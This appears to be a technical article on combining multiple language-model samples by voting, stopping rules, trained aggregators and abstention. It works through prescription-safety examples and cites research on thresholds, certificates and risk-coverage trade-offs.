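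| Rule | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 60.0 | 980 | 1,040 | 6,980 |
| One of five | 0.5 | 4,013 | 4,014 | 4,062 |
| Two of five | 6.2 | 798 | 804 | 1,414 |
| Three of five | 32.6 | 84 | 117 | 3,345 |
| Four of five | 94.4 | 5 | 99 | 9,440 |
| Five of five | 166.4 | 0.1 | 166 | 16,639 |

The four-of-five rule makes the fewest errors, but it costs nearly seven times as much as two of five and only slightly less than flagging every prescription without asking a model (9,800).

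### How to find the best threshold

Because 2% of prescriptions are dangerous, the odds that a given prescription is dangerous start at 1 to 49. Each flag multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.1, or 7, and each vote for "safe" multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or one third. After five votes, the chance of danger is 0.2% with one flag, 3.6% with two, 44% with three and 94% with four.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a prescription does less expected harm than passing it whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. Two flags are enough to meet that threshold, even though 96% of prescriptions with exactly two flags are safe. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the chance of danger would have to be above 50%, which takes four flags.

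The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let b be the share of cases that are dangerous, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Let d be the probability that one vote flags a dangerous case and f, which must be lower, the probability that it flags a safe one. With j flags among n independent votes, the system should raise the alarm if

b × M × d^j × (1 − d)^(n − j) > (1 − b) × F × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j).

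Taking logarithms and solving for j gives the best threshold:

k = {n × ln[(1 − f)/(1 − d)] + ln[(1 − b)F/(bM)]} / ln[d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d))], rounded up.

In the example, this is (5.49 − 0.71) / 3.04 = 1.57, so k is 2. Only the second term depends on the base rate and on how bad each mistake is. It falls when dangerous cases are more common or misses are worse. With 2% of cases dangerous, a simple majority of five is the best rule if a miss is between 1.3 and 27 times as bad as a false alarm. Two of five is best from 27 to 567 times, and one of five from 567 to about 11,900. Above that, flagging every case is best.

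The first term grows with the number of votes, so the relative harm of the two mistakes matters less in a large vote. With 101 independent votes, the best threshold is 37 flags when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and 38 when they are equally bad, both well below the 51 needed for a majority. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that a large group approaches perfect accuracy only if the required share of votes lies between f and d. If each sample flagged only 40% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, it would be right 89% of the time on average, but a simple majority of 101 would miss nearly every dangerous case, while a threshold of a quarter of the votes would catch almost all of them.

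Designers who cannot quantify the harm of a miss can instead limit one kind of error and minimize the other. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes this method, called Neyman–Pearson detection. A hospital willing to miss at most 5% of dangerous prescriptions would choose the two-of-five rule, which misses 3.1%, over three-of-five, which misses 16.3%.

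### Votes that differ in quality

The formula comes from engineers' work on combining alarms from radar and other sensors. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for independent detectors that may differ in accuracy. The rule adds ln(d/f) for each detector that raises the alarm and ln[(1 − d)/(1 − f)] for each that does not, using that detector's own rates. The system raises the alarm if the total exceeds ln[(1 − b)F/(bM)]. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) show in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that the rule reduces to counting alarms when all the detectors are equally accurate.

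When detectors differ in quality, the voting rule should account for which ones flagged a case as well as how many did. Suppose two models have the rates in the example, and a third, better model flags 90% of dangerous prescriptions and 5% of safe ones. If only one of the three flags a prescription, the chance of danger is 3.9% when it is the better model and 0.5% when it is one of the weaker models, so the system should raise the alarm only in the first case.

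A yes-or-no vote also discards how sure each detector was. In an example from Thomopoulos and colleagues, four sensors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate. A two-of-four rule has a 1.4% false-alarm rate and detects 99.95% of targets. Pooling the sensors' raw measurements cuts false alarms to 0.1% and raises detection to 99.98%. Using confidence may help less with language models, since Bahuguna and Althoubi found the models' confidence scores of little use for choosing between conflicting answers.

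Instead of lowering the threshold, a designer can tell the model to flag anything doubtful. Doing both can be expensive. Suppose a cautious prompt raises the detection rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. The best rule is then four of five, at a cost of 1,305, compared with 6,498 for two of five. Marshall and colleagues study voters who have already adjusted to the costs in this way, so they recommend a larger majority, not a smaller one, as misses become more costly.

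### Dangers that every sample misses

No voting threshold can catch a danger that every sample misses. Suppose all the samples miss the same 40 of the 200 dangerous prescriptions, perhaps because these involve an interaction that the model does not know about. Those misses add 4,000 to the cost of every voting rule. If the samples catch the other 160 at the same rate as before, the total cost is 5,291 for two of five, 6,693 for three of five and 9,780 for a single sample, which is almost as much as flagging everything.

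Misses shared across samples can also change which rule is best. A model with a measured average detection rate of 70% might never flag 40 of the dangerous prescriptions and flag each of the other 160 with probability 0.875. The weighted error total is then 4,341 if three of five votes are required and 4,816 if two are, so the simple majority is better. Requiring only two votes still produces over 700 more false alarms, but it can prevent only two or three more misses.

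*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to dependent votes, but the extended rule needs the correlations among every pair, every three and every larger group of detectors. A simpler method is to take cases with known answers and find what share of those with exactly two flags were dangerous. If the share is above 1 in 101, two flags should raise the alarm. This method needs a lot of data when dangerous cases are rare. At the rates in the original example, 1,000 prescriptions would include about 20 dangerous ones, and only two or three of those would have exactly two flags.

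*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a low threshold for rejection with language models. Fourteen models judged whether feedback on students' faulty programs was valid. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A simple majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A rule that let any four judges reject feedback raised that to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

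The gain was modest because the judges tended to catch the same errors. If each had independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, lowering the threshold from seven rejections to four would have raised the share caught from 4% to 48%. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

Designers must also decide how to treat missing votes. In their test, almost 10% of the judges' verdicts were initially unusable, mostly because of formatting problems. A rule that counts rejections treats a missing verdict as an approval, while a rule that counts approvals treats it as a rejection. If a wrong approval is the worse mistake, the system should request a new verdict or count the missing one as a rejection.

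### Counting free-text answers

Many answers are free text rather than a simple "dangerous" or "safe", so the same advice can appear in different words. Suppose a model gives five sampled answers about a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Two read "Continue warfarin", and the others read "Stop warfarin", "Discontinue warfarin" and "Warfarin should be withdrawn". A count of identical texts returns "Continue warfarin" with two votes, although three answers recommend stopping it.

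Software therefore has to merge answers by meaning before it counts them, which can introduce errors. A method that relies on similar wording might group "Continue warfarin" with "Discontinue warfarin". An overly strict method might separate "Stop warfarin" from "Stop warfarin today" and split the vote.

*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) measured how often different methods chose an answer from the largest group among ten samples. The paper's own method adds a few trained tokens to the end of each answer, uses them to represent its meaning as a list of numbers, and picks the answer most similar to the others. The table gives averages for three models. The first row is calculated from the paper's detailed results.

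| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the ten at random | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Ask the model to pick the most consistent answer | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| Oh and Lee's method | 97.8% | 92.4% |

Asking the model to find the consensus was barely better than choosing at random. For the long answers, GPT-4.1 decided which group was largest, so the benchmark may contain merging errors too. Oh and Lee's method found the majority more reliably than asking the model to choose, but it improved quality little, raising average scores on long answers by less than one point.

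Voting can make long professional answers worse. *PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) tested three Gemini models on 300 hard finance questions, scoring the answers against experts' marking criteria. Self-consistency lowered all three models' scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 0.271 with one answer to 0.240 with eight samples. A system that combined the best parts of four differently produced answers, rather than voting, scored 0.393, but its combined answer could contain advice that none of the four had given as a whole.

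A designer can avoid much of the merging problem by having the model end each sample with a label from a fixed list, such as "continue", "stop" or "ask a specialist", and taking the vote on the labels. This works only if the labels reflect every difference that matters, since two samples labeled "continue" may still recommend different doses.

### When majorities contradict each other

Some decisions have several parts, and the majority answers on the parts can contradict the majority answer on the whole. Suppose a prescription is dangerous if the patient still takes warfarin and the new drug interacts with it. Three samples each answer both questions and draw the conclusion that follows.

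| | Still takes warfarin? | New drug interacts? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Sample 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each sample is consistent: the patient takes warfarin, the new drug interacts with it, and the prescription is not dangerous. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It first attracted attention in law, where three judges might find by majority that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable.

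List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can at once accept every combination of individually consistent votes, treat all voters alike, apply the same rule to every question, and always return a complete and logically consistent set of answers.

Voting on the parts and deriving the conclusion from the results would flag this prescription, while voting only on the conclusion would pass it. When a danger requires several conditions to hold at once, voting on the parts raises the alarm at least as often as voting on the conclusion, because any majority for the conclusion is also a majority for each condition. Choosing between the two methods therefore has an effect similar to changing k.

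For example, suppose each of three samples judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently. When both conditions hold, voting on the parts detects the danger 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion detects it 70% of the time. When only one holds, voting on the parts raises a false alarm 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the parts is therefore better here if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm, but it can produce a decision that no sample supports. In List and Pettit's example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for giving it up, yet all three workers vote against doing so.

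Counting each sample's full set of answers as one vote, as MAKER did with moves and positions, guarantees a consistent result. In the warfarin example, though, all three sets differ, so the vote is tied. The designer could instead require a larger majority on each question and leave undecided any question that falls short. With three linked questions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes on each rules out contradictions. With three samples, the vote would have to be unanimous, so the system would leave all three questions about this prescription undecided. A later section covers the separate threshold that determines whether leaving a case undecided is worthwhile.

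## What does voting cost, and when should sampling stop?

A vote over ten samples costs about ten times as much as one answer, and most of the accuracy gained by voting usually comes from the first five to ten samples. A designer can save money by stopping once the samples agree, but no stopping rule can check whether the answer they agree on is right. In the tests below, money was often better spent on a better model than on more samples.

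### The bill for ten samples

Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) lists GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. A 500-token question with a 200-token answer therefore costs $0.0010 + $0.0016 = $0.0026.

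The table applies that price to 10,000 cases and adds the error rates Mouzouni measured for GPT-4.1 on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The last column divides each row's extra cost by the number of additional errors avoided.

| Samples per case | Cost of 10,000 cases | Error rate | Cost of each further error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26 | 6.4% | – |
| 5 | $130 | 4.8% | $0.65 |
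| 10 | $260 | 4.6% | $6.50 |
| 20 | $520 | 4.6% | no further errors avoided |

Going from five samples to ten corrected one answer out of 500, so the $6.50 estimate is very rough. It would still be a low price for avoiding a serious medical or legal error, so cost is seldom the main objection to a larger vote when answers are short. A bigger problem is that the extra samples may not prevent any errors. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 20 samples lowered GPT-4.1's error rate only from 21.2% to 20.0%.

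Long reasoning raises the cost of voting. At the same prices, a model that wrote 20,000 tokens per answer would cost about 16 cents a sample, so a ten-sample vote on 10,000 cases would cost about $16,000.

The money for extra samples may instead buy an answer from a better model. GPT-4.1 nano costs a twentieth as much as GPT-4.1, so ten nano samples cost half as much as one GPT-4.1 answer. On MMLU, the ten-sample vote was right 66.5% of the time and a single GPT-4.1 answer 78.8%. Twenty nano samples would cost the same as one GPT-4.1 answer but would be unlikely to close that gap. But price is an imperfect guide to quality, because GPT-4.1 mini costs a fifth as much as GPT-4.1 and its single answers were right 78.6% of the time.

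Ten samples need not take ten times as long as one if they run in parallel, but the vote may have to wait for the slowest. If 5% of samples take more than a minute, about 40% of ten-sample votes will too. The system can ignore slow samples that can no longer change the result, for instance once six of the ten have agreed. Rules that stop sampling early save money by drawing samples one at a time or in small batches, but this takes longer.

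### How many samples identify the model's favourite answer?

The number of samples needed depends on the top-two gap, d, which is the favourite's lead in probability over its closest rival. The earlier bound for this gap is easiest to derive with only two possible answers. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the favourite and −1 if it gives the other answer, so the expected score is d. The vote can fail to pick the favourite only if the total of the n scores, S, is zero or less.

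For any positive number s, the quantity e^(−sS) is at least 1 whenever S is zero or less, and it is never negative. The chance of a miss is therefore no greater than the average value of e^(−sS). Because the samples are independent, this average is the average for one sample raised to the power n. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, puts the average for one sample at no more than e^(−sd + s²/2). Choosing s = d makes this as small as possible and gives

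chance of missing the favourite ≤ e^(−nd²/2).

Drawing n = 2 × ln(1/ε) / d² samples is enough to keep that chance below ε. The table compares this number with an exact binomial calculation for ε = 5%.

| Probabilities of the two answers | Top-two gap | Samples by the bound | Samples actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 10 | 3 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 17 | 7 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.2 | 150 | 67 |
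| 55% and 45% | 0.1 | 600 | about 270 |

The bound requires more than twice as many samples as necessary. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) derives tighter bounds that are harder to read.

All these figures concern the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with 80% probability, a vote over 17 samples has at least a 95% chance of returning it. When Cordero-Encinar and Duncan write at one point that enough samples guarantee a "correct" vote, they mean a vote that matches the model's most probable answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that agreement cannot replace calibration on cases with known answers.

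### Stopping when the samples agree

A designer doesn't know the gap in advance, and it differs from question to question. Adaptive rules, such as MAKER's lead-by-k vote, therefore determine after each sample whether to draw another. One of the simplest, early-stopping self-consistency, ends the vote when the last few samples all give the same answer.

In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several rules on 80 questions each from GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They drew 16 answers to every question from the small model Qwen2.5-7B and applied each rule to the same stored answers. BARS is their own method, and the certificate in the table is their re-implementation of one by Cordero-Encinar and Duncan. The next few paragraphs explain both.

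| Rule | GSM8K: average samples | GSM8K: right | MATH: average samples | MATH: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 81.2% | 1 | 48.8% |
| Fixed vote of 8 | 8 | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% |
| Fixed vote of 16 | 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% |
| Stop when three recent samples agree | 4.3 | 88.8% | 6.0 | 73.8% |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | 15.8 | 88.8% | 15.8 | 73.8% |
| BARS | 6.2 | 93.8% of the 65 answered | 7.8 | 82.5% of the 40 answered |

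Stopping once three samples matched was as accurate as a fixed vote of 16 and used only about 4 to 6 samples. But this rule doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer is the model's most likely one. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first three samples will agree 28% of the time, and in 23% of those cases they will agree on the less likely answer.

### Certificates that allow for peeking

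An ordinary statistical test doesn't fix this, because it assumes that the number of samples was chosen beforehand. Each extra look at the votes is another chance to mistake luck for a real lead. Even if two answers are equally likely, someone who tests after every sample will eventually find a significant lead if they keep sampling long enough.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate accounts for repeated checks of the vote by tracking an imaginary bet. In a simplified version, the bet starts at $1. Each vote for the current leader multiplies it by 1.6, and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.4. If the leader is in fact no more probable than the runner-up, the bet makes no money on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, however long sampling goes on. Sampling can therefore stop as soon as the bet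 reaches $20, with an error rate of at most 5%. Once the first sample has set a leader, seven more votes for it in a row are enough, since 1.6⁷ is about 26.8. One vote for the runner-up raises the number of votes the leader needs from seven to nine.

The full method also runs a second bet, that the leader is more common than all the other answers combined, excluding the runner-up. It stops only when both bets succeed, which makes it slow when the errors are spread over many different answers. In the earlier example, the correct answer has 30% and the wrong ones have 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The second bet compares the leader's 30% with a combined 50%, so it will almost certainly fail, yet a plain vote over 301 samples would pick the correct answer 98% of the time.

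On MATH-500, with a limit of 100 samples and an error level of 10%, the certificate used an average of 75 samples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 62.2%, the same as with all 100. A fixed vote of ten samples reached 61.6%, so most of the samples added hardly any accuracy and mainly helped confirm which answer the model was most likely to give.

Mouzouni derives a different rule that works with any number of possible answers and finds that it can't stop before 53 samples at the 5% level, even if all of them agree. The rule requires the observed gap after k samples to exceed

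3 × √(ln(2k(k + 1)/0.05) / (2k)).

A unanimous vote has a gap of 1, and the threshold first drops below 1 at 53 samples (it is 1.002 at 52 and 0.994 at 53), so the rule can't stop any earlier. Few people would pay for 53 samples on every question. Mouzouni's tests had a limit of 20 samples, so the rule never stopped early. A looser rule without the guarantee used about ten samples per question, which saved nothing compared with a fixed vote of ten.

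The figure of 53 applies to that rule, not to certificates in general. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that needed only about 12 samples on average when the open model Qwen3-30B judged emergency-room cases, including how urgent a patient's condition is and whether to admit the patient. With that average number of samples, the method certified the model's most common answer at least 98% of the time.

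CITE stops sampling when two conditions hold. First, the chosen answer must be far enough ahead of the runner-up, which CITE tests with a bet like the one above. Second, the chosen answer's probability must exceed the highest probability that an unseen answer could plausibly have. After 12 samples, for example, CITE's formula puts that limit at about 35%. This second condition replaces the test against all the other answers combined, so CITE works better when errors are scattered. In one simulation meant to resemble a language model's answers, it certified the favourite within 512 samples in 93% of runs. The Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples.

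CITE requires someone to name the answer to be tested before sampling begins. Ota and colleagues leave open how many samples it would take to test whichever answer is leading. CITE therefore suits a hospital that wants to check whether a model's most common answer matches a doctor's proposed decision, but it is less suited to a system that starts with no proposal.

These certificates also assume independent samples. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) warns that when samples are correlated, a rule may certify that an answer is the most likely one given the particular reasoning drawn for this prompt, when the user wants to know whether it is the model's most likely answer in general. For instance, if a system saved money by branching all its samples from one opening passage of reasoning, their agreement would be weak evidence of what the model would answer after a different opening.

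### A rule that can refuse

Liu and colleagues designed BARS to refuse when its budget looks too small to settle the vote, whereas the rules so far always answer eventually. As samples arrive, BARS takes the observed gap between the top two answers' vote shares, subtracts a margin of error, and checks whether the result clears a threshold, which was 0.3 in the tests on real questions. With nine votes to one, the gap is 0.80 and the margin 0.38, so the result of 0.42 passes. With seven votes to three, the gap is 0.40 and the margin 0.58, so the result is negative and fails.

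After a pass, BARS keeps sampling until it gets a run of identical answers, then returns the overall majority. If no pass comes in time, it estimates whether the remaining budget could settle the answer. If so, it uses that budget and returns the majority. Otherwise, it refuses to answer.

On GSM8K, BARS used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight-sample vote and declined to answer 15 of the 80 questions (18.8%). It gave four wrong answers, and the fixed vote gave nine. But the majority of all 16 stored samples was right on ten of the declined questions, so declining withheld ten correct answers while avoiding five errors.

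On MATH, the paper's method declined 40 of the 80 questions and gave seven wrong answers, compared with 21 for a fixed vote of 16 samples. The paper's abstract describes the declined questions as ones the model is unable to solve, but the 16-sample majority was right on 26 of them. Each set had only 80 questions, too few to establish statistically that accuracy improved on the answered questions.

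BARS also used more samples on both sets than waiting for three matching samples did, and on MATH it used only 3% fewer than a vote of eight. Its advantage is that it can refuse, and the next section examines whether refusing controls risk better than voting.

A second version of BARS has proven error limits but needs many samples. In simulations with a budget of 1,000 samples, it answered 3% of cases when the top-two gap was 0.4. When the gap was 0.8, it answered every case but used 997 samples on average. Better mathematics could reduce the number of samples needed, but there is a limit. Liu and colleagues prove that with two possible answers, the number of samples any reliable rule needs grows at least in proportion to 1/d².

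### What else can the money buy?

Every rule above can only choose among answers the model has already given. Ma and Zhang measured this limit in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, using 150 recent competition mathematics questions and three open reasoning models, with 16 samples per vote. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared somewhere among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among the samples would have left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

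Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers to each question, from various sources, and replaced the majority answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The table shows the net change in correct answers per 100 cases. The figures for the second models are averages over three pairs of models.

| Source of the eight extra answers | Votes changed if 5 of 8 agree | Net gain, 5 of 8 | Net gain, 6 of 8 | Net gain, 8 of 8 |
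|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | 1.0 | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Programs that the model wrote, then executed | 5.0 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | 11.3 | +8.6 | +5.0 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | 4.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model changed almost nothing. When the first vote was wrong, the eight new answers split among themselves 60% of the time and repeated the original error 31% of the time.

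Executed programs were more useful. When five of the eight had to agree, they fixed 2.8 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.7. Requiring six fixed 2.6 and introduced none, which matters if replacing a right answer with a wrong one would be especially hard to defend. Running a program is only a partial check, because the program may solve a different problem from the one asked. On 29% of the wrongly decided questions, fewer than five of the eight programs produced a usable answer.

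The more accurate model gave the largest gain, fixing 9.0 errors per 100 cases and introducing about 0.4, but a designer with access to that model could use it from the start. The weakest model in the study, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 69.6% with a vote over 16 of its own answers. Using eight answers from Qwen3-30B, with a threshold of five out of eight, raised this to 83.6%. A vote over the same eight Qwen answers alone scored 84.0%, so the weaker model's 16 samples added computation but did not improve accuracy.

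Combining the two stronger models looked better. Starting from gpt-oss-20b's vote and using Qwen3-30B as the helper gave about 86% accuracy, two points above Qwen's eight answers alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. Ma and Zhang recommend trying the more accurate model alone before building a system to correct a weaker one. They did not compare the options at equal total cost, so a much cheaper weak model could still be worth keeping for easy cases.

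Another option is to ask a model once whether an answer is right. Mouzouni estimates that a call to GPT-4.1 as a judge costs about as much as one more sample. But the judge approved 86% of GPT-4.1's wrong first answers on MMLU and 93% of the GPT-4.1 programs that failed their tests. Asking the judge repeatedly and taking a majority hardly changed its approval rate on the one benchmark where Mouzouni reports trying it. Where tests exist, running them is a better check than asking a judge.

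### Models trained to combine answers

A model can also read all the samples and write its own final answer. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained AggLM, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, to do this for mathematics. It receives a problem and eight attempted solutions, with instructions to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. In training, it earned a reward whenever its final answer matched the known correct answer.

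The table shows its results on the 2025 AIME competition, where all the attempted solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B, the model AggLM was trained from.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One sample | 35.7% |
| Best of eight, chosen by a 72-billion-parameter scoring model | 40.4% |
| Same small model combines eight, without training | 44.9% |
| Majority vote of eight | 45.9% |
| AggLM combines eight | 50.0% |
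| At least one of the eight samples right | 61.4% |

AggLM beat majority voting by about three to five points on four competitions, and on three of them it did better with eight samples than a vote did with 16. The gain came from training, since the untrained model did slightly worse than the vote. AggLM helped most when few samples agreed, and did about as well as the vote when most of them agreed.

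The mix of training examples also mattered. Zhao and colleagues trained on cases where the majority was wrong, plus half as many where it was right. A version trained only on cases where the majority was wrong scored 46.1% on the same competition, barely more than the vote. Each competition has only 30 problems, though the researchers averaged scores over many sets of samples.

Unlike a vote, an aggregator can give an answer that none of the samples contained, whether right or wrong. Training one takes thousands of problems with known answers. AggLM's training problems came from a collection of about 40,000 in mathematics, and few hospitals or courts have anything comparable.

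## Does abstaining control risk better than voting?

Abstaining can make a system's answers more reliable than voting alone can, but only if some signal separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Vote share is often a useful signal, but if most samples repeat the same mistake, abstaining when agreement is low can remove right answers and keep wrong ones.

### Coverage and selective risk

Voting changes which answer the system gives, while abstaining lets it leave some cases unanswered. Coverage is the fraction of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

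No single score can replace reporting both the share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72%, compared with 4.95%). Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

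For a fair comparison, researchers rank the cases by a confidence score and calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to 100%. Plotting these rates gives a risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average error rate across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as the system answers fewer cases, rather than staying flat as it would with a random score.

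### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a system draws many samples for each of 1,000 cases, and each case has two possible answers. On 800 cases, 90% of the samples are right. On 120 cases, 60% are right, and on the other 80 only 20% are. A majority vote gets 920 cases right, compared with an average of 808 for a single sample.

If the system abstains whenever the vote share is below 75%, it withholds the 120 cases with a 60% share, all of which the vote got right. It still answers the 80 cases the vote got wrong, because 80% of the samples in those cases agree on the wrong answer. Accuracy among the answered cases falls from 92.0% to 90.9%.

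| Policy | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, answer everything | 1,000 | 192 | 19.2% |
| Vote, answer everything | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Vote, abstain below a 75% share | 880 | 80 | 9.1% |
| One sample, abstain below an 85% share | 800 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Vote, abstain below an 85% share | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| Vote, abstain if an outside check objects | 880 | 10 | 1.1% |

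A threshold of 85% would remove every error but also withhold 120 right answers. The vote corrects the random errors in the 800 easy cases, and abstention removes the 80 cases where the vote is wrong. Voting alone leaves an error rate of 8%, and abstaining but returning one random sample instead of the majority answer leaves 10%.

The 85% threshold works only because the wrong answers have slightly less agreement than most of the right ones, and because the system draws enough samples to detect the difference. With ten samples per case, a rule requiring nine to agree would answer 62% of the cases and get 4.8% of those wrong. If only 5% of the samples had been right on the 80 hard cases, no threshold would help, because the errors would have the highest vote shares.

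An outside check can do better. Suppose a check against a drug interaction database flags 70 of the 80 wrong answers and 50 of the 920 right ones. The system would withhold those 120 cases, as many as under the 75% rule, but its selective risk would be 1.1% instead of 9.1%.

### Chow's rule

Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on what it costs to withhold an answer. C. K. Chow derived the best rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let A be the cost of abstaining, E the cost of an error and r the chance that the answer is wrong. Answering has an expected cost of r × E, so the system should answer only if

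r < A/E.

If a pharmacist's review costs $20 and a wrong answer does $20,000 of harm on average, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 0.1%.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule with the penalty for an error set to 1. If the penalty for abstaining is c, the system abstains when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − c. The value of c can differ between cases, for instance because a delay matters more in an emergency. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If c is 0.2, a designer needs to know only whether the answer is more than 80% likely to be right, not whether the figure is 88% or 96%.

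In the 1,000-case example, the 85% threshold withholds 200 cases to avoid 80 errors, so it is worthwhile if abstaining is less than 40% as bad as an error. The 75% threshold is never worthwhile, because it avoids no errors. The outside check withholds 80 fewer cases than the 85% threshold but lets through ten errors. It is better than the 85% threshold only if an error is less than eight times as bad as abstaining.

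Chow's rule applies to each case, so it can be stricter than a limit on selective risk, which is an average. Suppose a system is certain to be right about 900 patients and has a 40% chance of error on each of another 100. If it answers for all 1,000, its selective risk is 4%, which meets a 5% limit even though the 100 patients still face a 40% chance of error. If abstaining is considered 5% as bad as an error, Chow's rule would withhold answers for those 100.

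### Setting a threshold on known cases

A designer can't apply Chow's rule directly to a vote share, because a vote share is not the chance that an answer is right. But they can use a calibration set, a collection of cases with known answers, to find out how many wrong answers each threshold accepts.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, did this with Google's Gemini Pro. The model gave one greedy answer to each question and ten more at a temperature of 0.9. One of the confidence scores was the number of those ten that matched the greedy answer, as judged by the same model. For a calibration set of n questions, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

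(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where W is the number of wrong answers that the system would give on the calibration set and α is the permitted error rate. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, W can be at most 49. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for an error on the next, unseen question.

This guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. It also limits errors as a share of all questions asked, not just those answered. A system that answered 100 of 1,000 questions and got 50 of them wrong would meet a 5% limit even though half its answers were wrong.

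The proof relies on this way of counting because abstaining more never increases the number of wrong answers, but it can increase selective risk, as it did from 8.0% to 9.1% in the example. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't catch errors the model makes with complete confidence.

### How many known cases does a low limit need?

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set a limit on selective risk itself. For each possible threshold, their method counts the answers the system would give on the calibration set and the errors among them. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. The method chooses the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose upper limit is within the target. If no threshold meets the target, it reports the target as unattainable.

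Suppose four of 200 accepted answers are wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 4.5%. A simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality gives 10.7%.

A system that makes no errors in n accepted cases may still have a nonzero error rate. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in those n cases is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The table shows how many accepted cases a designer needs to certify three target error rates.

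| Target error rate | Exact limit, no errors | Exact limit, one error | Hoeffding limit, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |

To certify the 0.1% error rate in the pharmacy example, a hospital would need about 3,000 accepted cases with no errors. If the system abstained half the time, the hospital would have to test it on about 6,000 cases with known answers.

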